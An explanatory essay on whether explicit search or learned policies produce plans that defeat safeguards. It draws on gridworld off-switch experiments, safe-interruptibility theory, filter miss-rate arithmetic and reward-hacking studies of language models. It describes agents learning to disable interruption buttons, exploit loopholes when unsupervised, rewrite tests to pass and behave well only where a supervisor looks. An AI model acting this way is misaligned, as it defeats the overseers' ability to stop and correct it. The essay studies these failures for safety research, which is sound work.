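# Learned Policies and Explicit Search as Sources of Plans That Defeat Safeguards

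## Explicit search, learned policies and plans that get round safeguards

An AI system can choose its actions by explicit search or with a learned policy. In explicit search, the system generates alternative courses of action at decision time, predicts where each would lead, scores the predictions and takes the best. The standard example is a chess program that works through thousands of continuations before each move. A learned policy is a function, produced in advance by training, that maps situations to actions or to probabilities of actions, such as a chess network that takes in the board once and outputs a move. The difference matters for safety because a wide enough search for ways to reach a goal will also find ways that defeat the limits people have put on the system.

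A safeguard is anything meant to stop or limit an AI system's actions, such as an off-switch, a permission check or a rule about scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a demanding example called interruptibility, under which human operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. A circumvention is a course of action that succeeds only because it avoids a safeguard, disables it or makes it ineffective. This definition excludes accidents, such as a robot brushing against its off-switch on a route that would have worked anyway.

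### A planner on a grid with an off-switch

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a very small example in which a robot has to cross a warehouse, drawn as a grid, to reach a goal. The direct route goes through a narrow corridor with an interruption tile, which half of the time halts the robot until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but going to it makes the route longer. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each time step loses 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route takes 8 steps and the route by the button takes 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), so a run without an interruption earns 42 points by the direct route and 38 by the button. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rebuilt the example as text for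 language models.

Write $s$ for the situation, $A(s)$ for the plans the planner generates, and $\hat V(s,a)$ for the value it predicts for plan $a$. Explicit search then picks

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} \hat V(s,a).$$

With a correct model of the grid, the direct route has an expected value of 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29, since a halted robot keeps losing a point per step until the end. The button route is worth 38, so the planner takes the detour. The calculation treats the tile as a 50% chance of a heavy loss and the button as a way to remove that risk for 4 points, with nothing to mark the interruption as a safeguard. The planner would take the detour even if interruption were much less likely. If the chance of interruption is $p$, the direct route is worth 42 − 142$p$, so the button route is better once $p$ exceeds 4/142, a little under 3%.

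The designers wanted the reverse. They gave the environment a hidden performance measure that counts reward only in runs without an interruption, and on that measure the direct route leads by 42 to 38. (Whether a robot trained by reward, with no planner, also learns to press the button is a separate matter.)

### Generating plans and filtering them

The obvious repair is to leave the planner alone and add a check on its output. In this generate-then-filter design a filter $F$ accepts or rejects each plan, and the system executes the best plan that $F$ accepts:

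$$a^*_F(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A(s),\; F(s,a)=\text{accept}} \hat V(s,a).$$

This works on the grid, where a filter that rejects every plan entering the button's cell leaves the direct route ranked highest, at −29. The filter has to reject many plans, though. A route through the button that takes $L$ steps earns 50 − $L$, so every such route shorter than 79 steps outranks the best permitted plan, even if it wanders for most of the episode. One test can reject them all only because they all enter the button's cell and the designer knows to check for that.

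In general, suppose that $N$ forbidden plans outrank the best permitted one. The planner works down its ranking and executes the first plan the filter accepts. If the filter misses each forbidden plan independently with probability $e$, it rejects all of them with probability $(1-e)^N$, and so a forbidden plan gets through with probability

$$1-(1-e)^N.$$

With $e$ = 0.01 and $N$ = 100, the chance that the filter misses at least one forbidden plan is about 63%. With the same $e$, the chance reaches 50% at 69 plans. For small $e$ the risk depends almost entirely on the product $eN$, so if the miss rate falls tenfold but the planner generates ten times as many high-scoring forbidden plans, the risk stays roughly the same. Keeping the risk to 1% with 100 such plans requires a miss rate of about one in 10,000.

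Deployed filters are far from that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. In a test, it missed 11% of 1,053 dangerous commands. After some hardening, it missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks built to defeat it. A coding agent doesn't work down a ranked list of forbidden plans, so putting these rates into the formula would not produce a forecast for that product. They do give a sense of how large $e$ is for a current filter on open-ended actions.

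The formula's weakest point is its assumption of independence. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows how large the resulting error can be when the same formula is used to calculate the chance that at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem is right. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%. The measured per-problem rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Checkers also share weak points. On a related benchmark, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

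For a fixed average miss rate, this kind of clumping makes the formula overestimate the chance of a failure. In the extreme case, the filter either catches all 100 forbidden plans or misses all 100, and the chance of a failure is 1%, not 63%. But the failures are then concentrated in particular situations, where the filter fails every time and a second filter with the same blind spot doesn't help. On the grid, a filter with the wrong coordinates for the button accepts every route that crosses the button. The misses of Anthropic's classifier also clump. In most of those the company examined for *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent.

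Assuming independence also hides an opposite effect. Developers measure $e$ on some sample of plans, but the plans that matter are the highest-ranked ones, and the filter may be less accurate on those. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a related selection effect in language models that attempt mathematics problems repeatedly until a checker passes an answer. It gives the share of passing answers that are wrong as $(1-\alpha)\epsilon/\rho$, where $\alpha$ is the proportion of attempts that are correct, $\epsilon$ is the rate at which the checker passes wrong ones and $\rho$ is the overall pass rate. The expected share rises with the number of attempts it took to get a pass. A plan that passes a filter after many rejections deserves similar suspicion.

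*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that blocking one plan tends to promote a similar plan that keeps what made the first attractive but falls just outside the prohibition. This would help explain why there would be 100 forbidden plans rather than two or three. For example, a system charged with making people happy but forbidden to administer heroin will probably find another chemical that does much the same. The argument applies only if the system is searching, the domain is too rich for anyone to list the relevant alternatives, and the system lacks a complete specification of what people value. In tic-tac-toe, a prohibition on the center square holds because one can check every other square and see that none is a substitute. The grid with one button is closer to tic-tac-toe than to a warehouse.

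### Learned policies and amortized optimization

A learned policy involves optimization as well, but at a different time. Write it as $a = \pi_\theta(s)$, where the parameters $\theta$ are the network's weights. Training chooses them to do well on average over a collection $D$ of situations,

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\big[\,\ell(\pi_\theta(s), s)\,\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how bad an output is for its situation. After that the weights stay fixed and each decision takes one evaluation of the function. The system may still pick the most probable action from the policy's output, which is a maximum of a kind, but no step of the procedure requires a prediction of what any action would lead to.

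This is generally called amortized optimization, after the accounting practice of spreading a cost over time, because most of the computation happens once, in training, and each later decision needs little more. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, defines a fully amortized model as one that maps a context to a solution without access to the objective the solution is meant to optimize. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network handles a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes eight seconds. Amos also defines a semi-amortized model, which uses the objective, usually to improve the solution over several rounds, so there is no sharp line between learned policies and explicit search.

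Chess shows how much a policy can learn from a search. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, trained a network to reproduce how often a tree search had visited each move. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started from that network, which they describe as a product of search that does not search at run time. Networks of this type reach roughly master strength from a single forward pass, one run from input to output. Ratings vary with the setting, however. Miłosz and colleagues cite an earlier chess network, with almost no search, that rated 2895 against people playing fast games online and 2299 in a tournament of chess engines.

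### Millidge's distinction

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) brought this vocabulary into AI safety. Direct optimization, Millidge's term for explicit search, computes a response to each situation as it arises. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from situations to good responses and then generalizes from it. One commenter gave the example of a developer with a reward model, a network that scores answers. The developer can have a language model generate many answers and keep the best-scoring one, or train the language model to produce high-scoring answers on the first attempt. Both methods use the reward model, but only the first runs it when a user asks a question.

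Millidge's main claim is that direct optimizers and amortized systems differ in how, and how easily, they can be made to do what people want. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from anything it has done before, and its designers control only the objective. An amortized system's behavior in new situations depends on how well its learned function generalizes, and should mostly stay near what it did in training. Its designers can shape the training data as well as the reward. Millidge thought amortized systems were likely to be "much safer overall", with misgeneralization as the main danger. He also linked them to shard theory, which describes trained agents as bundles of context-dependent influences.

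The claim drew objections on the forum where it appeared. One commenter pointed out that extra computation in reinforcement learning mostly produces more experience, and that wide enough experience will include the outcomes a direct optimizer would have found. Removing those outcomes from the data could then be as hard as filtering the search. I think this limits the argument from data, because staying near what a policy did in training is reassuring only if training contained no circumvention of safeguards.

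A second commenter objected that almost any system counts as "modelling a distribution", so describing a system that way is not enough to show that it is benign.

Millidge guessed, with high uncertainty, that capable systems would combine the two and rely mostly on the amortized part, as people do when they act from habit and plan only when a task is new or hard. Chess engines already combine them. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes the strongest engines of its time as tree searches that rely on learned estimates of value. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues put a better network inside Leela's search. This added over 100 points to Leela's Elo rating and led to tournament victories over Stockfish, its main rival. In April 2026, Leela was rated 3444 and Stockfish 3652 on one list, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*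 (2026). Such hybrids still generate alternatives, so they have the filter problem too.

### A system that lists no alternatives

If filters are fragile because planners keep proposing forbidden plans, one possible solution is a system that never lists alternative plans. The hope is that such a system would have no forbidden plans to reject. In the formula, $N$ would be zero, and so would the chance of a forbidden plan getting past the filter, however bad the filter was.

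The thesis is partly right. Without explicit search, a system doesn't use extra computing time when it acts to consider more plans, and it doesn't rank plans so that the best-scoring loophole comes first. But whether an action circumvents a safeguard depends on what the action does, however the system chose it. A robot that walks over the button has disabled its interruption whether or not it compared the two routes. A system without explicit search can still produce such an action in three ways.

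A robot may learn to get round a safeguard during training. If it presses the button by chance and its reward goes up, training can store that action in the weights as a response that the situation directly triggers. The robot tried out the alternatives while it was learning, so a filter on the finished system's plans never checked them.

The network may also search internally. Even if the policy is evaluated only once per decision, a forward pass through many layers leaves some room to represent both routes, predict where each ends and favor the better one. Forbidden alternatives would then exist inside the network, where an outside filter cannot read them. Millidge raised this possibility in a postscript but thought the fixed length of a forward pass made powerful internal search difficult.

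Finally, repeated use of a policy can amount to a search even if no single use does. A language model that writes out its reasoning reads its own earlier text at every step, so it can write down both the corridor and the button and compare them. An agent that acts, observes the result and acts again can try one route after another in the world. In both cases the alternatives appear as text or actions, which a filter can inspect.

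## How training by reward teaches a policy to get round a safeguard without search

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by letting it act, scoring the results with a reward and adjusting the weights to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. This works only if the behavior varies. Some algorithms add random actions, while others sample each action from the policy's own probabilities, so unlikely actions sometimes occur. One of these actions may defeat a safeguard by chance. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a robot that an operator sometimes has to stop with a red button. In one trial, the robot makes a random move that blocks the way to the button. That trial runs longer and earns more reward, so the update makes the move more likely. After enough repetitions, the policy blocks the button as soon as the situation arises.

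This process searches over behaviors during training. Each trial tests a candidate behavior, and the reward is its score. The robot never has to predict what blocking the button would do, or represent the button as something that could stop it.

### A worked example

A simplified version of the off-switch grid shows how quickly training by reward can teach a policy to get round a safeguard. The goal is still worth 50 points, each step subtracts 1 and the tile halts the robot half of the time, but the direct route now takes 10 steps and the detour by the button takes 14. For simplicity, we assume that a halted robot loses the same 10 points for its steps as one that arrives, although it loses more on the original grid. The direct route then returns 0.5 × 50 − 10 = 15 points on average, and the detour returns 50 − 14 = 36.

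Let $p$ be the probability that the policy takes the detour. A softmax policy converts numerical scores into probabilities, and with two options only the difference $z$ between their scores matters:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The average return is $J = 15(1-p) + 36p = 15 + 21p$. Policy-gradient methods change $z$ in proportion to the slope of $J$, which is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = 21\,p(1-p).$$

A real training run estimates this slope from sampled episodes. The update raises $z$ in proportion to $(1-p)$ times the return when the robot takes the detour, and lowers $z$ in proportion to $p$ times the return when it goes direct. Weighting each case by its frequency gives $36\,p(1-p) - 15\,p(1-p)$, the same slope. The factor $p$ appears because the policy learns about the detour only from episodes in which the robot takes it.

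With a learning rate of 0.1, the average update adds $2.1\,p(1-p)$ to $z$. If the detour starts out at $p_0 = 0.02$ and the updates are treated as a continuous process, the number needed to reach one half is

$$T = \frac{1}{0.1 \times 21}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right] \approx 27.$$

When the updates are taken one at a time, the probability of the detour rises slightly more slowly. It is 0.03 after 10 updates, 0.08 after 20, 0.35 after 27 and 0.59 after 29, and it passes 0.9 at update 35. A developer who tested the robot at update 20 would see it take the direct route in 92% of runs, but 15 updates later it would take the detour in more than 90%.

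The term $1/p_0$ dominates, so a rarer circumvention takes proportionally longer. From a starting probability of 0.002, the same calculation gives about 244 updates. If the starting probability is zero, the slope is also zero and updates never change it. A softmax policy never assigns an action a probability of exactly zero, but an action with a chance of one in a billion is unlikely to occur in a million episodes, so training on those episodes would probably not reinforce it either. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, in problems with a single situation, exact policy-gradient updates approach the best return at a rate of 1/$t$. The key inequality in that proof contains the best action's current probability, so it guarantees little progress while that probability is tiny.

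An explicit planner with a correct model doesn't depend on chance in this way. It computes 15 and 36 and takes the detour at its first decision, even if no robot has ever touched the button.

If interruptions begin only after training, the direct route earns 40 points in every training episode and the detour 36, so each update makes the detour less likely. Riedl and Harrison tested interruptions both during and after training on a small grid. Their robot earned 10 points for every step spent in a blue cell and lost 1 for every step elsewhere. A simulated human walked around and pressed a red button when passing it, which sent the robot away from the blue cell. When the presses began after training, the robot never disabled the button, was interrupted 50 times and earned 5,655 points. When the presses took place during training, it learned to walk to the button, disable it and return to the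 blue cell, and earned 9,945 points. Riedl and Harrison note that a button farther from the blue cell would take substantially longer to discover, which is consistent with the $1/p_0$ term.

### What two agents learned on the original grids

Leike and colleagues introduced the off-switch grid in 2017 and trained two standard agents on it. A2C is a policy-gradient method that also estimates expected reward to steady its updates. Rainbow is an extended form of Q-learning, which learns a value for each action and usually takes the highest-valued one. Neither agent had a planner or a model of the grid. Each used a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained for a million steps. Leike and colleagues ran 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter because A2C was unstable, so the results describe training that went fairly well.

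A2C learned to press the button that disables the interruption. Rainbow learned to ignore it and take the direct route.

Both agents failed on other grids in the collection. In one, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a 30-point penalty if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see when it is. Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Two more grids test reward hacking, which means getting a high training score in a way the designers did not intend. In a boat race that gives 3 points for crossing an arrow in the right direction, both agents moved back and forth over an arrow and never completed the course. In a garden that gives points for tomatoes that look watered, both learned to stand in a spot with a bucket, which made every tomato look watered. Leike and colleagues expected these failures because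 the algorithms only maximize the reward they receive. To explain the difference on the off-switch grid, they pointed to a theoretical result from the year before.

### Why the learning rule matters

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked under what conditions a learner that people keep interrupting will still learn to act as if no one would interrupt it again. They call such a learner safely interruptible. In their setup, an interruption overrides the learner's choice of action, for example by making it stand still, without changing its surroundings.

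Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After a step that yields reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, it moves that estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma$ gives later rewards slightly less weight. A related algorithm called Sarsa uses $r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action that actually came next.

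On the off-switch grid, "left" leads from the interruption tile toward the goal, and an interruption replaces it with "up", which runs into a wall. Q-learning values the tile by its best action, which is still "left", so interruptions don't reduce the tile's value. In the simplified example, Q-learning values the direct route at 40 points and the detour to the button at 36, so it doesn't spend four extra steps on the detour. Sarsa values the tile by the action actually taken there, which half of the time is the bump into the wall. It values the direct route at 15 points and the detour at 36, so it takes the detour. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change they call Safe Sarsa, in which the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy, as if the interruption had not happened.

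This depends on how the interruption is recorded in the training data. Rainbow was indifferent to interruption only after Leike and colleagues changed their code so that it learned from the action the robot performed ("up") instead of the one the network had proposed ("left"). Without that change, "left" would have failed half the time in the data. This probably also explains why Riedl and Harrison's robot learned to disable its button even though it used ordinary Q-learning. Its training data apparently recorded the remote control as a change in the robot's position, not as an action with its own value.

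The guarantee for Q-learning also holds only under demanding conditions. The robot must be able to get from any situation to any other, and it must try every action in every situation infinitely often while its random exploration fades. An interruption that always succeeded could prevent this, because the robot would never find out what lies beyond the tile. The proof therefore requires the interruption to fail sometimes, with a success rate that rises toward 1. One schedule it allows has a failure rate of $c/\ln t$ at step $t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, about one press in 14 would still fail after a million steps. Riedl and Harrison object that developers would have to find a workable schedule by trial and error. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies several agents learning together and repeats that Q-learning is safely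 interruptible only under conditions on exploration.

Orseau and Armstrong proved a similar result for an idealized planner that can learn any computable, deterministic environment. So a planner can also be indifferent to interruption if its designers keep interruptions out of the predictions it uses to compare plans.

### Algorithms that count interruptions

Leike and colleagues attributed the contrast between their agents to the standard distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. On-policy algorithms such as A2C and Sarsa learn the value of their current behavior, while off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn the value of a different policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction doesn't predict the outcome. They tested Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and evolution strategies, which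 randomly vary a policy's parameters and favor the variants with the highest total reward. The two versions of Sarsa were Virtual Sarsa, which makes the same correction as Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa, which uses the actions that actually occurred.

| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky | With a supervisor that simulates the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Exploits openly and is stopped |
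| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Exploits openly and is stopped |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulated task and exploits it there |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves in simulation and exploits in reality |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it does not disable the off-switch. Whether an algorithm disables the switch depends on whether the quantity it converges on includes the overridden actions. Leaving them out has a drawback, as the whisky column shows. On that grid, drinking gives the robot a small immediate reward but then makes its later moves mostly random. An algorithm that ignores interruptions also ignores this damage, so the robot drinks.

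The last column comes from an environment that Langlois and Everitt designed. A policy chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and both have a flaw it can exploit. Exploiting the real task earns 3 points and completing it honestly earns 2. In simulation, exploiting earns 1 point and honest completion earns 0. Before the policy acts on the real task, a supervisor runs it in simulation and, if it exploits the flaw there, aborts the real attempt with a penalty of 3 points. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that completes the simulated task honestly and exploits the real one.

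That result is probably the clearest case of a policy getting round a safeguard without search at decision time. The supervisor is a filter, and the policy passes it by behaving well only where the supervisor looks. But a policy for this environment has to cover only three situations, so it amounts to a short table of choices, too small to hold a model of the supervisor. Evolution strategies tried many such tables and kept the one that earned the most reward.

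### Exploration in language models

Developers now train many language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score better than the rest of their group. Basic GRPO scores each attempt as a whole by the reward it obtained, so Langlois and Everitt's reasoning suggests that it should take interruptions into account, as evolution strategies do. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly over policies could easily be made safely interruptible.

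Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the grids. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on all four. Training on the absent-supervisor grid opened a gap between their reward and the hidden measure of safe performance. Two of three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 points of reward and 10 on the hidden measure, consistent with always taking the shortcut. The largest model reached about 40 points of reward and 25 on the hidden measure, consistent with taking the long way round when the supervisor is present and the shortcut when it isn't.

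The smaller models never sampled the safe route, so they were never rewarded for it. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the outcome but didn't prevent it. Limited exploration therefore preserves whichever route the policy learns first, so it protects a safeguard only if the policy starts out respecting it.

Çağatan and Zhao did not train models on the off-switch grid, but they tested larger ones on it without training. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden measure, close to the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect.

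*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows the role of the starting probability more clearly. Models had to solve arithmetic puzzles by editing one file, while a second file tested the answer. A model could earn full reward by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or rewriting the test so that it always passed. Under reinforcement learning alone, six of eight models never learned to cheat and got better at the puzzles instead. Khalifa and colleagues then trained those six on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model before applying reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% that passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but most learned to cheat within about 100 steps. One ended up cheating in 96% of its answers, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout.

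The calculation with $p$ would predict this pattern, in which a behavior that training never samples stays absent and a rare one grows, but it is too simple in other respects. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes in the tests. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited a loophole. A policy that cheated more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner. Runs with identical settings also differed from one another, as did runs that took the same problems in a different order.

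There are two likely reasons. The calculation treats one situation in isolation, but in a network, reinforcing a trick on one problem can make it more likely on others. The calculation also fixes the advantage of the detour at 21 points, though the advantage depends on how well the policy does by honest means. Deng and colleagues found that starting with easy problems made onset earlier. They suggest that correct solutions become rare once the hard problems arrive, so the trick competes with fewer of them.

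More attempts per problem can also bring onset forward, because a larger group is more likely to contain a detour, and the calculation does capture this effect. At $p$ = 0.02, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of containing at least one detour, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. These experiments show how much the outcome depends on what training happens to sample, but they don't isolate a policy without search the way the grids do, because language models usually write out some reasoning before they answer.

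### Protection during training

A robot that has learned the detour makes no plan for a filter to inspect. A check on single actions can still block moves into the button's cell, if the designers know which cell that is. But if the check also runs during training, reward can teach the policy to get round it too. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a trained filter on its actions.

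Prevention therefore has to address both what the policy tries during training and what training rewards. It is difficult to keep a circumvention out of a long training run altogether. If each attempt has probability $p$ of containing it, the chance that it occurs at least once in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. This is the formula for a filter's failure, with attempts in place of plans. The runs of Deng and colleagues averaged about 59,000 attempts each, so a behavior with a one in 10,000 chance per attempt would almost certainly occur at least once in a run of that length. A single occurrence changes the policy very little, but later ones add to the change.

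Other work changes the reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes grid agents that receive the reward they would expect from rejecting a shutdown signal whether they accept it or not, plus 8 points for accepting. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained grid agents to be useful while showing no preference between longer and shorter episodes. They measure this neutrality as

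$$-\sum_l \Pr(L=l)\,\log_2 \Pr(L=l),$$

where $L$ is the length of the episode. The measure is highest when the agent makes every available length equally likely. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both neutrality and usefulness. However, if pressing a button lengthens the episode, a perfectly neutral agent with two lengths to choose from still presses it half of the time. The training removes the preference for a longer run without ruling out the action.

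These methods all require the designers to identify the safeguard and build it into the reward or the learning rule, which is feasible on a grid with one button. But according to Deng and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that loopholes in the environments where companies train language models had begun to appear faster than developers could filter or fix them.

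## How far a learned policy's stored responses carry into new situations

Suppose training has taught a robot to press the button on the off-switch grid, and its owners then send it to other warehouses. It may find the same button in the same place, a variant such as a lever in another aisle, or a new kind of safeguard, such as a supervisor who has to approve each delivery by radio. The robot's behavior depends on whether it has only stored a response, has generalized from its training, or searches for a plan each time.

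| | Same safeguard | Variant | New kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure storage | Repeats the circumvention | Repeats the old moves, which may no longer work | Has no relevant response |
| Generalization | Repeats the circumvention | Adapts it, if the variant shares the features the policy relies on | Depends on what the policy learned |
| Fresh search | Finds a circumvention if one pays | Finds a circumvention if one pays | Finds one if its model predicts what the safeguard does |

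Generalization is the hardest to predict, because several different lessons fit the same training. The policy may have learned to walk to a certain cell, to press buttons, or to remove whatever might stop it. All three policies would behave identically on the original grid, but only the third would interfere with the supervisor's radio.

Chess and Go are good for measuring how well a learned policy generalizes, because most games soon reach a position that was not in the training data, and the policy's moves can be compared with those found by search.

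### Training a policy to copy a search

A developer can run a search on many positions, record its answers and train a network to give the same answers from the position alone. This is a form of distillation, which means training one system to reproduce the output of another. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used it to build AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. At each move the program ran a tree search guided by its network. If the search visited move $a$ a total of $N_a$ times, its recommendation was

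$$q_a \propto N_a^{1/\tau},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ puts more weight on the most visited moves. Training then adjusted the network's move probabilities $p$ and its forecast $v$ of the winner to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result, 1 or −1, and the last term discourages large weights. The middle term is smallest when $p$ equals $q$, so it pulls the network toward the search's answer. The improved network then guided a stronger search, which gave the network better answers to copy.

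After the program had trained for 40 days and 29 million games, Silver and colleagues entered it in a tournament twice, once with its search and once as a bare network that played its most probable move. The bare network had an Elo rating of 3,055 and the full program 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. The bare network was within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, which had used search to beat the European champion in 2015, but more than 2,000 points behind the search it had learned from. Part of that larger gap probably comes from thinking time, since the tournament allowed five seconds per move and the searches in an earlier training run took about 0.4 seconds.

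*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes a similar experiment in chess with a fixed teacher. The chess engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million online games, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without looking any further ahead. Because it scores every move, a filter placed after it would still receive a ranked list of moves.

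Most of the test positions were new to the network. In a sample of 1,000 later games, 14.7% of positions had also occurred in training, mostly in the opening. In a set of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33% of the starting positions had. The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, and Stockfish, the engine whose evaluations it was trained on, solved 99.8% with 50 milliseconds per move. Since so few of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, the network must have generalized rather than worked as a lookup table. In a tournament, however, it was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711.

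The network saw only the current board, so it could not tell when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. The training data also gave every forced mate the same score of 100%, so the network did not learn to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five, and it could switch between winning plans until it drew or even lost. The developers worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network rated all of its top five moves as almost certain to win. A chess master who examined the games also found occasional tactical mistakes.

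The Chessformer network of Monroe and colleagues appears to have the strongest chess play without tree search published in 2025 and 2026. The network was rated 2374 when it chose a move in a single forward pass and 2466 when it scored every legal move, on a scale that put the earlier network at 2299. Miłosz and colleagues added about 17 points to the single-pass version by having it play against itself without search. These gains are small compared with what search adds, which *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured for a network trained on a limited computing budget.

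| Network | Search per move | Rating without tree search | Rating with it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 5 seconds | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* | 100,000 searches | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

Only the AlphaZero and Leela ratings come from the same tournament, so the others can't be compared across rows. The gap depends heavily on the amount of search, though in the 2026 experiment the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

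### Why the copy falls short

A policy can be worse than a search even in situations close to its training. Marino, Piché and colleagues, in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, studied networks that control simulated robots. Such a network maps a situation $s$ to numbers $\lambda$ that describe a distribution over actions, such as the average force on each joint and how much it varies. If $J_s(\lambda)$ measures how good that distribution is in situation $s$, then

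$$J_s(f_\phi(s)) \le \max_\lambda J_s(\lambda),$$

where $f_\phi$ is the network. An optimizer could adjust $\lambda$ for this one situation until nothing improved it. The network has to handle every situation with one set of weights, and it gets no feedback on its answer before it acts. The shortfall is called the amortization gap.

Marino and colleagues closed some of the gap by giving the network the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change in $\lambda$ would improve $J$, and letting it revise its output several times. This is a semi-amortized model in Amos's sense. For a simulated robot called Ant, runs from different starting points found two separate groups of good actions, whereas a direct network of the same kind settles on one. The gap had only a minor effect on how well the trained robots performed, but it did more harm during training, when poor estimates kept the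 robots from trying valuable actions.

A direct mapping also can't adapt when the objective changes. On the original off-switch grid, the detour to press the button is no longer worthwhile once the chance of interruption falls below about 3%. A planner with an updated model then stops pressing the button, but a policy that cannot observe the change keeps pressing it until someone retrains it.

Another problem with copying a search, according to Miłosz and colleagues, is that the training games come from a player that searches, while the copy makes weaker moves and so reaches different positions. They also show that its accuracy falls with depth. The Chessformer network finds 99.9% of forced mates in one move but 58% of those in five. Longer puzzles offer more chances to go wrong, but this explains very little of the drop, because a network that made errors on each move at the mate-in-one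 rate would still solve about 99.7% of five-move mates.

When Miłosz and colleagues trained the chess network on puzzles alone, its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing rating fell by 258 points. If safeguards resemble chess in this respect, a policy without search is more likely to transfer a circumvention to an unfamiliar setting if it takes one obvious step than if it takes five exact steps.

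### From ordinary chess to its variants

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a policy in conditions that roughly match the three cases. Their 270-million-parameter network learned to output Stockfish's preferred move directly. They first removed from its training data every position that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. On puzzles with such positions, the network still played legal moves 99.6% of the time. It completely solved 54.7% of these puzzles, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones.

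The network then played whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It placed third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black has to capture them all. Horde required a different version of Stockfish. About 96% of the network's moves in Horde were legal, so it applied the rules of chess much better than it adapted its strategy.

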